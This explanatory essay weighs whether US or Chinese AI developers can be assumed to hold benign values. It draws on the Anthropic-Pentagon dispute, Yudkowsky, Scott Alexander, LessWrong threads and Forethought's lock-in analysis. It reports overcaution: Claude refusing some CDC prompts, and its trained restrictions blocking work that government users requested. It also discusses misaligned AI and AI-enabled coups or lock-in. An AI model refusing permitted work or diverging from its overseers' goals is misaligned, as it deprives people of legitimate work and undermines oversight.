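# Whether a rival country's AI developers can be assumed to have benign values

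## What it would mean for a rival's AI developers to have benign values

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Politicians and researchers often describe this as a race between the two countries, and they disagree about how much risk a country should accept to win it. Part of that disagreement is about what the other side wants. Developers have benign values if their goals include the survival and wellbeing of people in general, including outsiders. Coming second may be tolerable if a rival's developers have such values, but a government might accept a considerable chance of disaster to come first if they do not.

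### The race argument and its unstated premise

People who argue for speed usually start from the premise that some country will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. They argue that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all others, and that a rival would misuse that lead. They conclude that their own country must get there first, even if hurrying makes an accident more likely.

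Versions of this argument are now common in Washington politics. Feng and Martínez (2026) reported in *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears* that the president casts AI as a critical race against China. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, called it "a moral race for our country" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI. In November 2026, the White House published *ICYMI* (2026), a release about a presidential interview from Shenzhen, whose headline included "Super Intelligence" alongside China and Iran.

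Bessent has also made the argument at greater length. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace summarised it for the journalist Derek Thompson as the claim that once China has superintelligence, it can demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold the United States in permanent subservience. This combines three beliefs: that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that China would use it that way, and that the result would be permanent. Writers on AI call this permanence lock-in, the fixing of one group's rule or values for a very long time. Sheehan disputes the first belief. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that people who work on nuclear security have a very hard time accepting it. His objection doesn't address the second belief, about China's intentions, which people seldom defend.

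A threat assessment normally considers both what a rival can do and what it intends. French nuclear missiles could hit American cities, but American planners do not treat them as a threat because they do not think France intends to attack. People who make the race argument tend to describe a rival's capabilities in detail (chips, data centres, test scores) but assume its intentions without examining them.

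The premise is harder to see when people use the argument to explain why nobody can slow down. Thompson often hears it in four steps: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it can't slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. There are two different possible reasons for the second step. A Chinese winner might do terrible things with an AI that obeyed it, or Chinese developers might lose control of their AI, in which case an American pause would only change where the disaster happened. The first reason is about values, while the second is about care and supports racing only if American developers would be more careful than Chinese ones, even in a hurry. Thompson adds that many people in the industry begin with "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend a strategy that depends on a view of China.

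Theorists who model such races give the premise a number, enmity, for how bad a rival's safe success would be for the loser.

### Four claims inside one word

Someone who calls a rival's developers benign may mean any of four things, and each can be true while the others are false.

1. **Survival.** The developers want humanity to survive.
2. **Concern for outsiders.** They care what happens to people outside their own country.
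3. **Soundness on reflection.** Their goals would still look good after careful thought, with the relevant facts known and the best objections heard.
4. **Care.** They take enough care to build AI that does what they intend.

Wanting humanity to survive is a weak test of benign values, because a developer could pass it while hoping that one nation will rule everyone else indefinitely. Bessent's scenario involves this kind of domination. Nobody in it wants extinction, so an assurance that Chinese engineers love their children would not address his concern. Conversely, a few people in AI would accept machines replacing humanity, and they need not favour their own country.

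Concern for outsiders, in turn, does not guarantee good goals. Suppose a team sincerely wants every person on earth to flourish and is certain that flourishing consists in living by one religious or political doctrine. Its goals are morally mistaken and would make the world much worse than it could be, even though the team holds them in good faith. Ordinarily such errors can be corrected, because critics survive and later generations change their minds. Educated people once defended slavery in good conscience, for example, and their descendants abolished it. Lock-in would prevent that correction, so soundness on reflection matters far more for a developer with a decisive strategic advantage than for one whose product competes with ten others. It is also the hardest of the four claims to check, because nobody can test even their own goals with much confidence.

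Care differs from the other three claims because it describes a developer's conduct and skill more than its wishes. A developer with admirable goals can still be careless by rushing or by trusting somebody else's work. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. If he is right, that is a reason to worry about their care, but not evidence of ill will. Care also affects how much the other three claims matter. A malicious developer who is good at controlling AI is more dangerous to outsiders than one who is bad at it, unless losing control would itself be the catastrophe.

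Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that American and Chinese delegations meeting in Beijing in May 2026 were planning a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Evidently, neither government wants a terrorist group to have such a tool. That fits the survival claim, but two states can agree on it while each expects the worst from the other. Bessent said on the same day that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance".

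### Developers, governments and AI systems

The question "Would China misuse superintelligence?" does not distinguish between the goals of the developers, their government and the AI system. The developers are the people and firms that build the AI. Their government may regulate them, buy from them or take over their work. The AI system may behave in ways that neither the developers nor the government wants.

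The AI system needs to be considered separately from its developers because they shape its goals through training instead of writing them in code. They train a large language model, the kind of system behind most current AI products, on enormous amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour through further training. Alignment is the work of getting the resulting system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and a misaligned system pursues others. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes this problem among the undisputed facts. Language models can produce responses that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision.

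Developers' values therefore affect the world only if two conditions hold. The developers must succeed in building their intentions into the system, and their government must let those intentions count. A Chinese engineer's kindness is reassuring only if both conditions hold, and the same is true of an American's. Calling a system "aligned" does not establish both, because a system that does what its developers intend will still serve a government's purposes if the developers agreed, or had to agree, to build it for them.

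### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States had an unusually well-documented case of an AI developer disagreeing with its own government. Anthropic, an American company, makes the Claude family of AI models, which defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) announced contracts of up to $200 million each for Anthropic and three other American developers. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department's own directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. According to the Congressional Research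 Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the department is not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading model in such weapons.

The company's chief executive gave a different kind of reason for each restriction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with AI that can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. His case for restricting fully autonomous weapons was mostly technical. He wrote that today's systems are too unreliable, though such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" later.

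Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic on 24 February 2026. He called its concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to yield. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Fortune (2026) reported.

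Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found that the company could not technically alter or shut down a model once the military had it, and that the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was "trust". A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas upheld a parallel exclusion for a 2–1 majority. He reasoned that Anthropic trains its own restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that the department could not be sure it would perform as needed in war. The statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before Katsas covers "any person". On 13 October,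 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

Much of the quarrel was about who decides how the armed forces fight, so it doesn't show that the developer was good and the government bad, or the reverse. Hegseth argued that the president and the voters should decide, not "unelected tech executives", and a person with thoroughly benign values could agree with him. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. A week after the break he wrote, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the company had much more in common with the department than it had differences. The government therefore used its strongest measures over a fairly narrow disagreement.

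What happened after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon matters more than the dispute itself for predicting a country's conduct from its developers' values. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. By September, the Pentagon was fast-tracking a migration to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). One firm's scruples made the government spend time and money but did not leave it without AI. American developers also do not share one view. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, while OpenAI itself was working with the Pentagon.

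In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the agency so the tasks could go ahead. The stakes were low, but for a while the model blocked work that both its developer and its government user wanted done.

### Who counts as foreign

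Everything so far has treated China as the rival, as most of the literature does. To Beijing, the rival developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Pentagon dispute looks rather different. Amodei opened his February statement with the importance of using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He credited the company with giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and with arguing for export controls on chips. The surveillance he refused was domestic, and he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The usage policy Anthropic had agreed with the department already allowed offensive cyber operations. A Chinese analyst could read all this, accept that Anthropic wants humanity to survive, and still find very little in the two refusals that shows concern for people in China.

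An American might reply that the adversary is the Chinese party and its state, and that the Chinese people too would be better off if democracies led in AI. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which goals hold up on reflection, and a Chinese official could make the same kind of argument about American capitalism. For people in India or Brazil, both sets of developers are foreign. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the pseudonymous blogger Tomás B. (2025) asked for the reasons behind an assumption that many of his readers had never needed to state.

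The debate concentrates on the United States and China because the race argument is persuasive only when a rival is close enough to win. In May 2026, IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* quoted Bessent as ranking the United States first in AI and China second, "trailing substantially". The debate also has an American slant because much of the writing in English is about what Washington should do. It asks what China would do with superintelligence far more often than what China has reason to expect from the United States.

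## The view that rival developers want people to live and live well

The most hopeful view of a rival country's AI developers is that they want roughly what everyone wants. Chinese engineers would die in an AI catastrophe along with American ones. If AI made both countries rich, neither would gain much by robbing or oppressing the other. And people's basic wishes may be similar enough across cultures that an AI serving one group well would serve the rest tolerably. Someone who accepts all this, whether in Washington or Beijing, can presume that the other country's developers have benign values without knowing much about them.

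### Self-preservation

The argument from self-preservation requires almost no assumptions about character. If people lost control of a superintelligence and it killed everyone, the dead would include the people who built it, their children and the officials who approved the work. The people responsible for most other harms can escape them. A general who starts a war can sit in a bunker, and a factory owner can live upwind of the smoke, but nobody could escape extinction. Even a selfish or cruel developer therefore has a strong reason to prevent it. This applies to Communists and libertarians alike, so an analyst can apply the argument to a foreign laboratory without knowing what its staff privately think. The exceptions are the few people in AI who would accept machines replacing humanity.

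People who want to live still take risks, however. Suppose that hurrying adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction and greatly improves a developer's chance of wealth or victory. A selfish developer would see this as a 1% risk of his own death, and mountaineers have accepted greater risks for smaller rewards. With eight billion people alive, the same decision adds 80 million expected deaths. Self-interest gives the developer some reason to be careful, but only for his own sake and perhaps his family's. If he is ill, it might even lead him to hurry, in the hope that superintelligence will cure him. And a developer who wants to live will still take no precautions against extinction from AI if he thinks it is science fiction.

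### Abundance and the secure ruler

A developer or official could want humanity to survive and still want to rule it. Eric Drexler, an engineer and early writer on nanotechnology, has argued that rapid growth would weaken that ambition. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), he imagined a world with a thousand times its present resources, where fighting over them might seem silly because cooperation would be a safer way to become better off. In a later work of the same title (Drexler, 2024), he argued that this holds even when dividing the resources is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

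In the model in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, two parties divide a stock of resources, and one of them can try to take 90% instead of half. Utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a party's wellbeing. If resources stay fixed, going from 50% to 90% multiplies a party's wealth by 1.8, which adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59 units of utility. Drexler considers that a strong incentive. If resources grow a thousandfold and the parties share them equally, each gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units. A party that takes 90% of the larger stock gains about 7.5 units, which is only slightly more than it would gain by sharing equally.

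The extra is still 0.59 units, but growth raises what the greedy party stands to lose. If a fight over shares would wreck the growth and leave the attacker where it started, the grab is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 92%. Abundance should therefore make two evenly matched countries more peaceful, since neither could count on such odds, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might well be able to. Some things that people fight over also don't grow, such as disputed territory or the authority to decide how everyone should live.

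*Beating China to ASI* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the blog Bayesian Investor, assumes that the AI obeys at least one person and imagines that person conquering the world. Such a ruler would probably feel secure enough not to need to suppress dissent, and would gain little from policies that hurt people. With superhuman advice on how to help people, even a slightly altruistic ruler could do a lot of good. The author expects most rulers who aren't psychopaths to use near-absolute power mostly for good.

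This view depends heavily on the ruler feeling secure. Someone still seeking absolute power has strong reasons to lock up opponents, and may have built a police state before the danger passes. The people who gain such power are also unlikely to be typical. The post predicts a winner who "knows a fair amount about seizing power", and its author has little confidence in the current leaders of China, the United States or OpenAI. The author concludes that leaders vary far more within each country than between the two. That is a reason to doubt that an American victory would be much safer, but it also undermines a general presumption of goodwill, because the outcome would depend on which individual won.

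### An AI that nobody would need to fight over

People who share basic wishes can still disagree widely about religion and government. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (an early AI safety organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed a design that would make such disagreements a poor reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. The paper begins with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend would take account of that. Similarly, the proposed AI would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree.

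People can agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to build. A hunter-gatherer who has never seen a paperclip would still not want anyone to create an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. People in Shanghai and Seattle could agree to reject a vast number of terrible societies, even if they never agree on a single good one. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that the AI should need less consensus to prevent a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into such a range.

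One of his stated aims was to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight" over the design. He thought the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. In 2004, people sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, much as people now ask about China. He replied that they would probably botch it and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, who would fill it with something equally useless and were far more likely to build an AI first.

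Yudkowsky then supposed that the terrorists had solved the technical problem. He reasoned that people that careful might also fear moral mistakes they could not see in themselves. They would still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but they would be terrified of ruining the future of Islam. They might therefore ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be pointless because he would refuse. The only advice he might take is advice he would also want them to follow, so it cannot favour anyone's creed. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to distrust his present self, to work out what a wiser version of himself would want, and to include the whole world in the exercise, and he decided to follow that advice too.

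A similar argument applies to plain selfishness. A man called Dennis may believe that he should own the world, but if advisers have to leave their own names out of their advice, none has a reason to recommend obeying him. Yudkowsky set aside every project run by people like Dennis, or by people without the moral caution to fear their own errors, and asked whether the remaining developers would have anything to fight over. "I honestly don't know", he wrote, but he thought they could agree not to care as long as none of them knew.

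The truce is fragile because it depends on neither side knowing the outcome. A side that could foresee losing would again have a motive to fight. The terrorists accept the design because they expect humanity, on reflection, to embrace Islam, while an atheist expects reflection to lead elsewhere, and they cannot both be right. Yudkowsky recognized this problem when he considered letting a human judge preview the outcome before anyone switched the AI on. He remarked that he would not want the terrorists to learn that everyone ends up an atheist. He would rather have them "think of Islam triumphant" and leave the machine alone.

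Nobody has built such AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, that it would be very hard to implement and that human values may not converge. It also notes that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Companies now train their models to follow instructions and principles that they choose, which gives outsiders the kind of motive he wanted to remove. His argument is still useful because it depends so little on a rival's morals. Two enemies with opposite creeds could choose the same design if each suspected that its own creed was wrong. The thought experiment assumes that much self-doubt, but it is unclear whether any government has it.

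### Dr. Good, Dr. Amoral and Dr. Evil

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the builder's intentions in *Should AI Be Open?* (December 2015), soon after OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit that would make its AI available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy had asked OpenAI's founders whether this would empower "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman, one of them, answered that most people are good and that many AIs would together contain the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought that both the question and the answer missed the main danger. If Dr. Evil really had a superintelligence that did what he told it, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because humanity had no right to expect that anybody at all would have usable control.

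Alexander proposed two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and he tests his own until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and just wants to finish first. He wishes nobody harm, but his AI will have no concern for people and will probably cut humanity's future short. He will also win any fair race because he skips the tests. Alexander hoped the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. He opposed publishing AI designs because Dr. Amoral could download them and start his machine while Dr. Good was still testing.

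Dr. Amoral presumably wants to live as much as Dr. Good does. An analyst who asked only whether a rival's developers wanted humanity to survive would therefore approve of both men and miss the difference that decides whether anyone survives. The size of Dr. Amoral's head start is less certain. Alexander's later post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, gives an estimate from people in AI laboratories that proposed safety testing would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. Dr. Good could easily keep up if that were all he had to do, but testing a superintelligence until he was truly confident in it could take far longer than complying with a modest law.

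Alexander worried little about domination. He asked whether Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, would make a worse ruler than the politicians people already have, especially if he had a superintelligent adviser and scarcity had ended. Alexander would still have preferred constitutional government, but he considered losing it far less bad than extinction. He also recalled that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, "mostly failed to press its advantage". This is evidence that a state can hold a great lead without using it to conquer the world, but it is a single case, and the lead lasted only four years. A superintelligence that could easily disarm every rival would be a stronger temptation than a small stock of atomic bombs.

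He made two exceptions to his indifference to Dr. Evil. If an AI could overtake the American military almost overnight and still obey its owner, he wrote, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". He also accepted that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, people would have to worry about who controlled it. He expected control to be hard and thought progress might be sudden. So far AI has improved over years, several companies are at similar levels, and customers can mostly get it to do what they ask. This is closer to the slow case than he feared, so developers' intentions deserve more attention now than he gave them in 2015.

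### Why assume that Chinese AI would be worse?

By April 2025 the worry had moved from mad doctors to China. Tomás B., a citizen of neither China nor the United States, questioned this worry. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that a great power could make a superintelligence serve its national interest, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under an AI aligned with the American Constitution or with "Marxism with Chinese characteristics". He saw no obvious reason to cheer for either. He added that the Chinese Communist Party seemed well ahead if the intelligence of the governing class mattered.

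The question drew 87 comments on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Few of the commenters claimed any expertise on China, so the thread is more useful for its arguments than as evidence about the country. Some preferred American AI because they thought accidents would be harder to hide in the United States, or that more people there were working on safety. Others could not choose. Afterimage, another non-American, expected both governments to take over their countries' AI projects before these reached superintelligence, just as no government would have left the first atomic bomb to a private company. Afterimage found "no clear winner" when comparing the two leaders' willingness to set up a world government. Afterimage gave America a slight edge overall, but had trouble imagining a good outcome for people who were neither American nor Chinese.

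A commenter, martinkunev, doubted American motives in particular. Many Americans seemed to martinkunev to believe that they knew what was good for other people, and calls for an AI Manhattan Project sounded like calls for global domination. Another commenter replied that the same belief makes Americans think about what they can provide for the rest of the world, whereas people in China had usually seemed puzzled that a country might not put itself first. A third commenter feared the American attitude for that very reason. A government that thinks its values are universal has a reason to impose them everywhere, while one that thinks they suit only its own people may leave foreigners alone.

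A commenter called sammyboiz made the most positive case for China, arguing that its government would share the gains from AI more equally than America's. Sammyboiz said that American productivity growth over the past fifty years had enriched the very wealthy while workers' wages stagnated, and that an American superintelligence would continue this trend, leaving most people powerless and living at best on a basic income from the state. The Chinese Communist Party, in sammyboiz's view, keeps its capitalists under control and might use AI to give everyone a life of communist luxury. China lacks American free speech, but sammyboiz thought fair distribution was at least a hundred times more important.

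Jackson Wagner answered that the record was much more mixed. In China's favour, he credited Xi Jinping with a sincere belief in common dignity and cited the reduction of extreme poverty and Xi's "Common Prosperity" campaign against inequality. But Xi also opposes what he calls "welfarism", meaning generous benefits that might make people lazy, and in recessions he prefers investing in strategic industries to helping households buy things. Wagner thought America was more likely to change course, because it holds elections and because mass unemployment caused by AI would transform its politics. He also noted that Altman has long supported a universal basic income. Tomás B.'s original question reveals a gap on both sides of this exchange, since nearly all the evidence concerns how each government treats its own citizens. A state could divide the wealth from a superintelligence equally among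 1.4 billion Chinese or some 340 million Americans and send nothing to Nigeria.

Other commenters questioned whether national values differ enough to matter. One cited the political scientist Christian Welzel, who in 2011 used World Values Survey data from 87 countries to test whether Asians resist ideas such as personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression. According to the commenter, Japan scored above the United States and Britain, and the gap between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant once Welzel controlled for education and other measures of development. This supports the idea that basic wishes overlap, at least among ordinary people. But when someone imagined a hundred random Americans writing an AI's constitution, another commenter pointed out that neither a party committee nor an AI company's board is a random sample of the public.

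In December 2025, *Beating China to ASI* reached a similar conclusion more systematically, by comparing a Chinese and an American victory in several possible futures. The paper weakly favored China if attack ads and foreign manipulation ruined elections, because it expected China's professional elite to be harder to manipulate. If AI removed the threat of strikes and revolts that once led elites to share power, it expected both countries to become about equally authoritarian. It clearly favored the United States mainly in a future where AI left governments much as they are, which it considered the least likely. Overall, it found "only a minor preference" for an American winner. A reader who expects governments to change slowly would favor the United States considerably more based on the same comparisons.

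Afterimage found no clear winner largely because both governments looked bad, which is different from finding that both sides are benign. That kind of neutrality weakens the case for taking risks to beat China, but it doesn't make a Chinese or an American victory safe for anybody else.

### Outsiders, dissidents and future people

The argument establishes the survival claim, one of the four that "benign" can cover. Nearly all developers and officials in both countries can be expected to want humanity to continue. The argument gives much weaker support to the claim that developers care about outsiders, because a developer's wish to survive protects only those who would die alongside the developer. Abundance would mean that generosity required little sacrifice, but it would still depend on somebody wanting to be generous.

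Dissidents are in the same position as foreigners. Wagner brought up the repression in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, and another commenter mentioned the American detention camp at Guantanamo Bay. The officials responsible did not have to risk their own lives or their children's, so a wish to stay alive gave them no reason to stop.

Future people have even less protection. Someone who cares about himself, his children and his grandchildren has a personal stake in roughly the next hundred years. Permanent authoritarian rule could last far longer, and its founders might live comfortably under it and believe it was best for everyone. The argument therefore gives little support to the third claim, that the developers' values are sound on reflection. Yudkowsky's cautious terrorists would leave room for correction, but fear of extinction does not make people cautious in that way.

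Self-preservation gives some support to the fourth claim, that developers will take care, because a developer who believes a mistake could kill him has a reason to check his work. How much he checks depends on how large he thinks the danger is and how badly he wants to win. Dr. Amoral could check too little just because he underestimates the danger.

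## The view that a rival government would use AI for morally mistaken ends

A government can want humanity to survive, keep firm control of its AI and still use it to make the world much worse. Its leaders may sincerely believe that one party should guide society forever, or that people who reject the true faith deserve to suffer. Writers who worry that China would use AI this way are not much reassured that Chinese engineers fear extinction as much as anyone. These writers expect the engineers to build what the state asks for and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to decide how to use it. Chinese officials describe their aims very differently, but these writers judge the party by its record.

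The world has always had bad governments and has outlived them, so the fear of a Chinese victory depends on how long bad rule could last as well as how bad it would be.

### Rule without soldiers, police and officials

Dictators need other people to make arrests, read mail and fire on crowds. *AI-enabled coups*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that this dependence spreads power through society, because soldiers, civil servants and workers can refuse. Refusal often fails, but rulers can never be sure that it will. In the spring of 1989, Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The leadership imprisoned him and sent other units. That October, security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march past, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

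AI could remove this uncertainty in stages, probably beginning with surveillance. Human censors can read only a small part of what people write, but a capable model could read all of it and list everyone who seems to disagree with the government. AI could then do the state's office work, so officials could no longer slow the government down by stalling or resigning. Armed drones and robots could eventually replace soldiers and police. If machines also did most of the work in the economy, a general strike would achieve nothing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that present autocracies are limited by "how inhumane" people are willing to be, and that autocracies using AI would not have this limit.

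Disobedience may have been a weaker check than this suggests. David Althaus and his co-authors, who have written about ideological fanaticism, observe that internal protest has not brought down the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

AI might weaken those checks too. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a government that writes a constitution, trains an AI to understand and enforce it, and puts that AI in charge of its military and police machines. The government stores copies in several places, so if later versions change as they learn, officials can reload the original and test them against it. The essay compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their Constitution. Rulers might also use new medicine to live indefinitely, or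 leave AI copies of themselves. The essay imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his own copies. A government might also choose the preferences of the next generation, most of whom would probably be AI systems. It would then not need to spy on its citizens, because it would know they would never rebel.

Foreign enemies would still threaten such a regime unless it dominated the world or defence had become far easier than attack, and the essay treats both as real possibilities. The essay uses Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's definition of lock-in, under which a feature of the world is locked in once its long-run outcome is much less uncertain than before. Laws and leaders could still change under this definition, but the powerful would only ever hold values from a much narrower range.

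The lock-in argument assumes that a ruler can build AI that stays loyal for centuries, but no developer can guarantee that even its next model will be loyal. The argument would also apply equally to an American president or the head of a company. It explains why the winner's values would matter so much, but anyone using it against China must also show that the Chinese government's values are worse.

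### Amodei's ranking and Anthropic's two scenarios

Amodei makes that separate case in the same essay. He asks the reader to imagine powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to consider who would own it. He worries most about those with the best access to AI, the most political power or a history of repression. He ranks the CCP first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. It has used that surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome within China. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries that host large data centres third and AI companies fourth, though he finds it "somewhat awkward" to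 include the companies.

He considers several reasons for hope and finds none sufficient. Nuclear weapons might deter a conqueror, but AI might learn to find missile submarines, or win over a country through surveillance and propaganda without giving it a clear moment to retaliate. People could build defences against hostile AI, but he thinks they would need comparably powerful AI, and a leader might pull too far ahead because each generation of AI helps to build the next. A stable balance between the powers would prevent conquest, but people inside each autocracy would still be trapped, much as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

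Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) presents two scenarios for the year in which the company expects AI to transform the world. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones ("distillation"). Democracies then lead by 12 to 24 months, write the rules for AI and talk to China about safety from a position of strength. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese firms catch up or move ahead. The CCP uses the best models to automate repression, and authoritarian governments shape the world's rules.

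Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario. It competes with low-cost Chinese models, and the policies it recommends would keep their makers short of chips, stop them from learning from Claude and encourage foreign customers to buy American. It would benefit from these policies even if the CCP were harmless. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing customers linked to the party. But the choice of scenarios deserves some suspicion. They differ mainly in who leads and vary little in how well an American leader behaves, although Amodei had ranked democratic governments as the second most serious danger four months earlier.

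### Repression at home and aggression abroad

Most of the evidence in both documents concerns people the Chinese government already rules. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Amodei's argument strange for this reason. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. A government may treat its own citizens brutally and still leave other countries alone, just as a democracy that treats its citizens well may invade its neighbours.

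China's military record gives this objection some force. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has since fought two wars in Iraq and spent twenty years in Afghanistan. Judging only by recent invasions, someone in a small country would have more reason to fear the United States than China.

People who consider China expansionist point to Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has never ruled out taking by force. They also cite the bases it has built on disputed reefs in the South China Sea and a 2020 border clash that killed 20 Indian soldiers. Anthropic also cites Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments, exports of surveillance technology that have helped other autocrats stifle dissent, and the Chinese military's plan to use AI to overtake the American military. Sceptics reply that Beijing regards Taiwan and the reefs as its own territory,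 and that none of this suggests it wants to govern distant countries such as Brazil.

The facts fit both accounts, because while China is weaker than the United States, it would behave much the same whether it had a few limited claims or was starting an unlimited programme. Some of China's restraint may also be due to American power, in which case it would end if China gained a decisive strategic advantage. Americans can at least point to their country's restraint when it alone had nuclear weapons.

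Domestic repression is better evidence of how a government would act after it wins than of whether it will start a war, because it shows how the government treats people who cannot resist. Today those people are mostly its own citizens, but if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, they would include everyone. *Beating China to ASI* makes the usual reply that a ruler with nobody left to fear has little reason to repress anyone.

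### Delaney's comfortable but closed future

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), Oscar Delaney tried to imagine life in a future under the Chinese Communist Party. He reasoned mostly as a utilitarian, adding up welfare across everyone who might ever live, and concluded that the average person would probably do fairly well. Delaney, who is not American, also wondered whether he favoured the United States only because he had more friends there.

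He thought that rulers with superintelligence might need less repression than today's rulers do. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the government, protest and dissident speech would threaten it less. Small drones could incapacitate anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to control what people said. Central planning has a poor record, but superintelligent planners would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine.

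Delaney himself raised the main objection to expecting gentler rule, that authoritarian governments have rarely loosened their control even when firmly entrenched. Free speech may also have little value if it cannot change anything. Delaney expected somewhat more personal freedom than China has now, but was "far from confident".

Delaney's argument about minorities is harder to accept. He expected nearly everyone in such a future to be culturally Han Chinese, because the government might assimilate the others by force or leave them out when it settled space. He called the persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs in this century deeply tragic, but argued that it would weigh very little in a total that included trillions of future people. A Uyghur reader would not find this reassuring, since the persecution would count for little partly because it had succeeded, leaving few Uyghurs among those future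 people. Delaney acknowledged that this future looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

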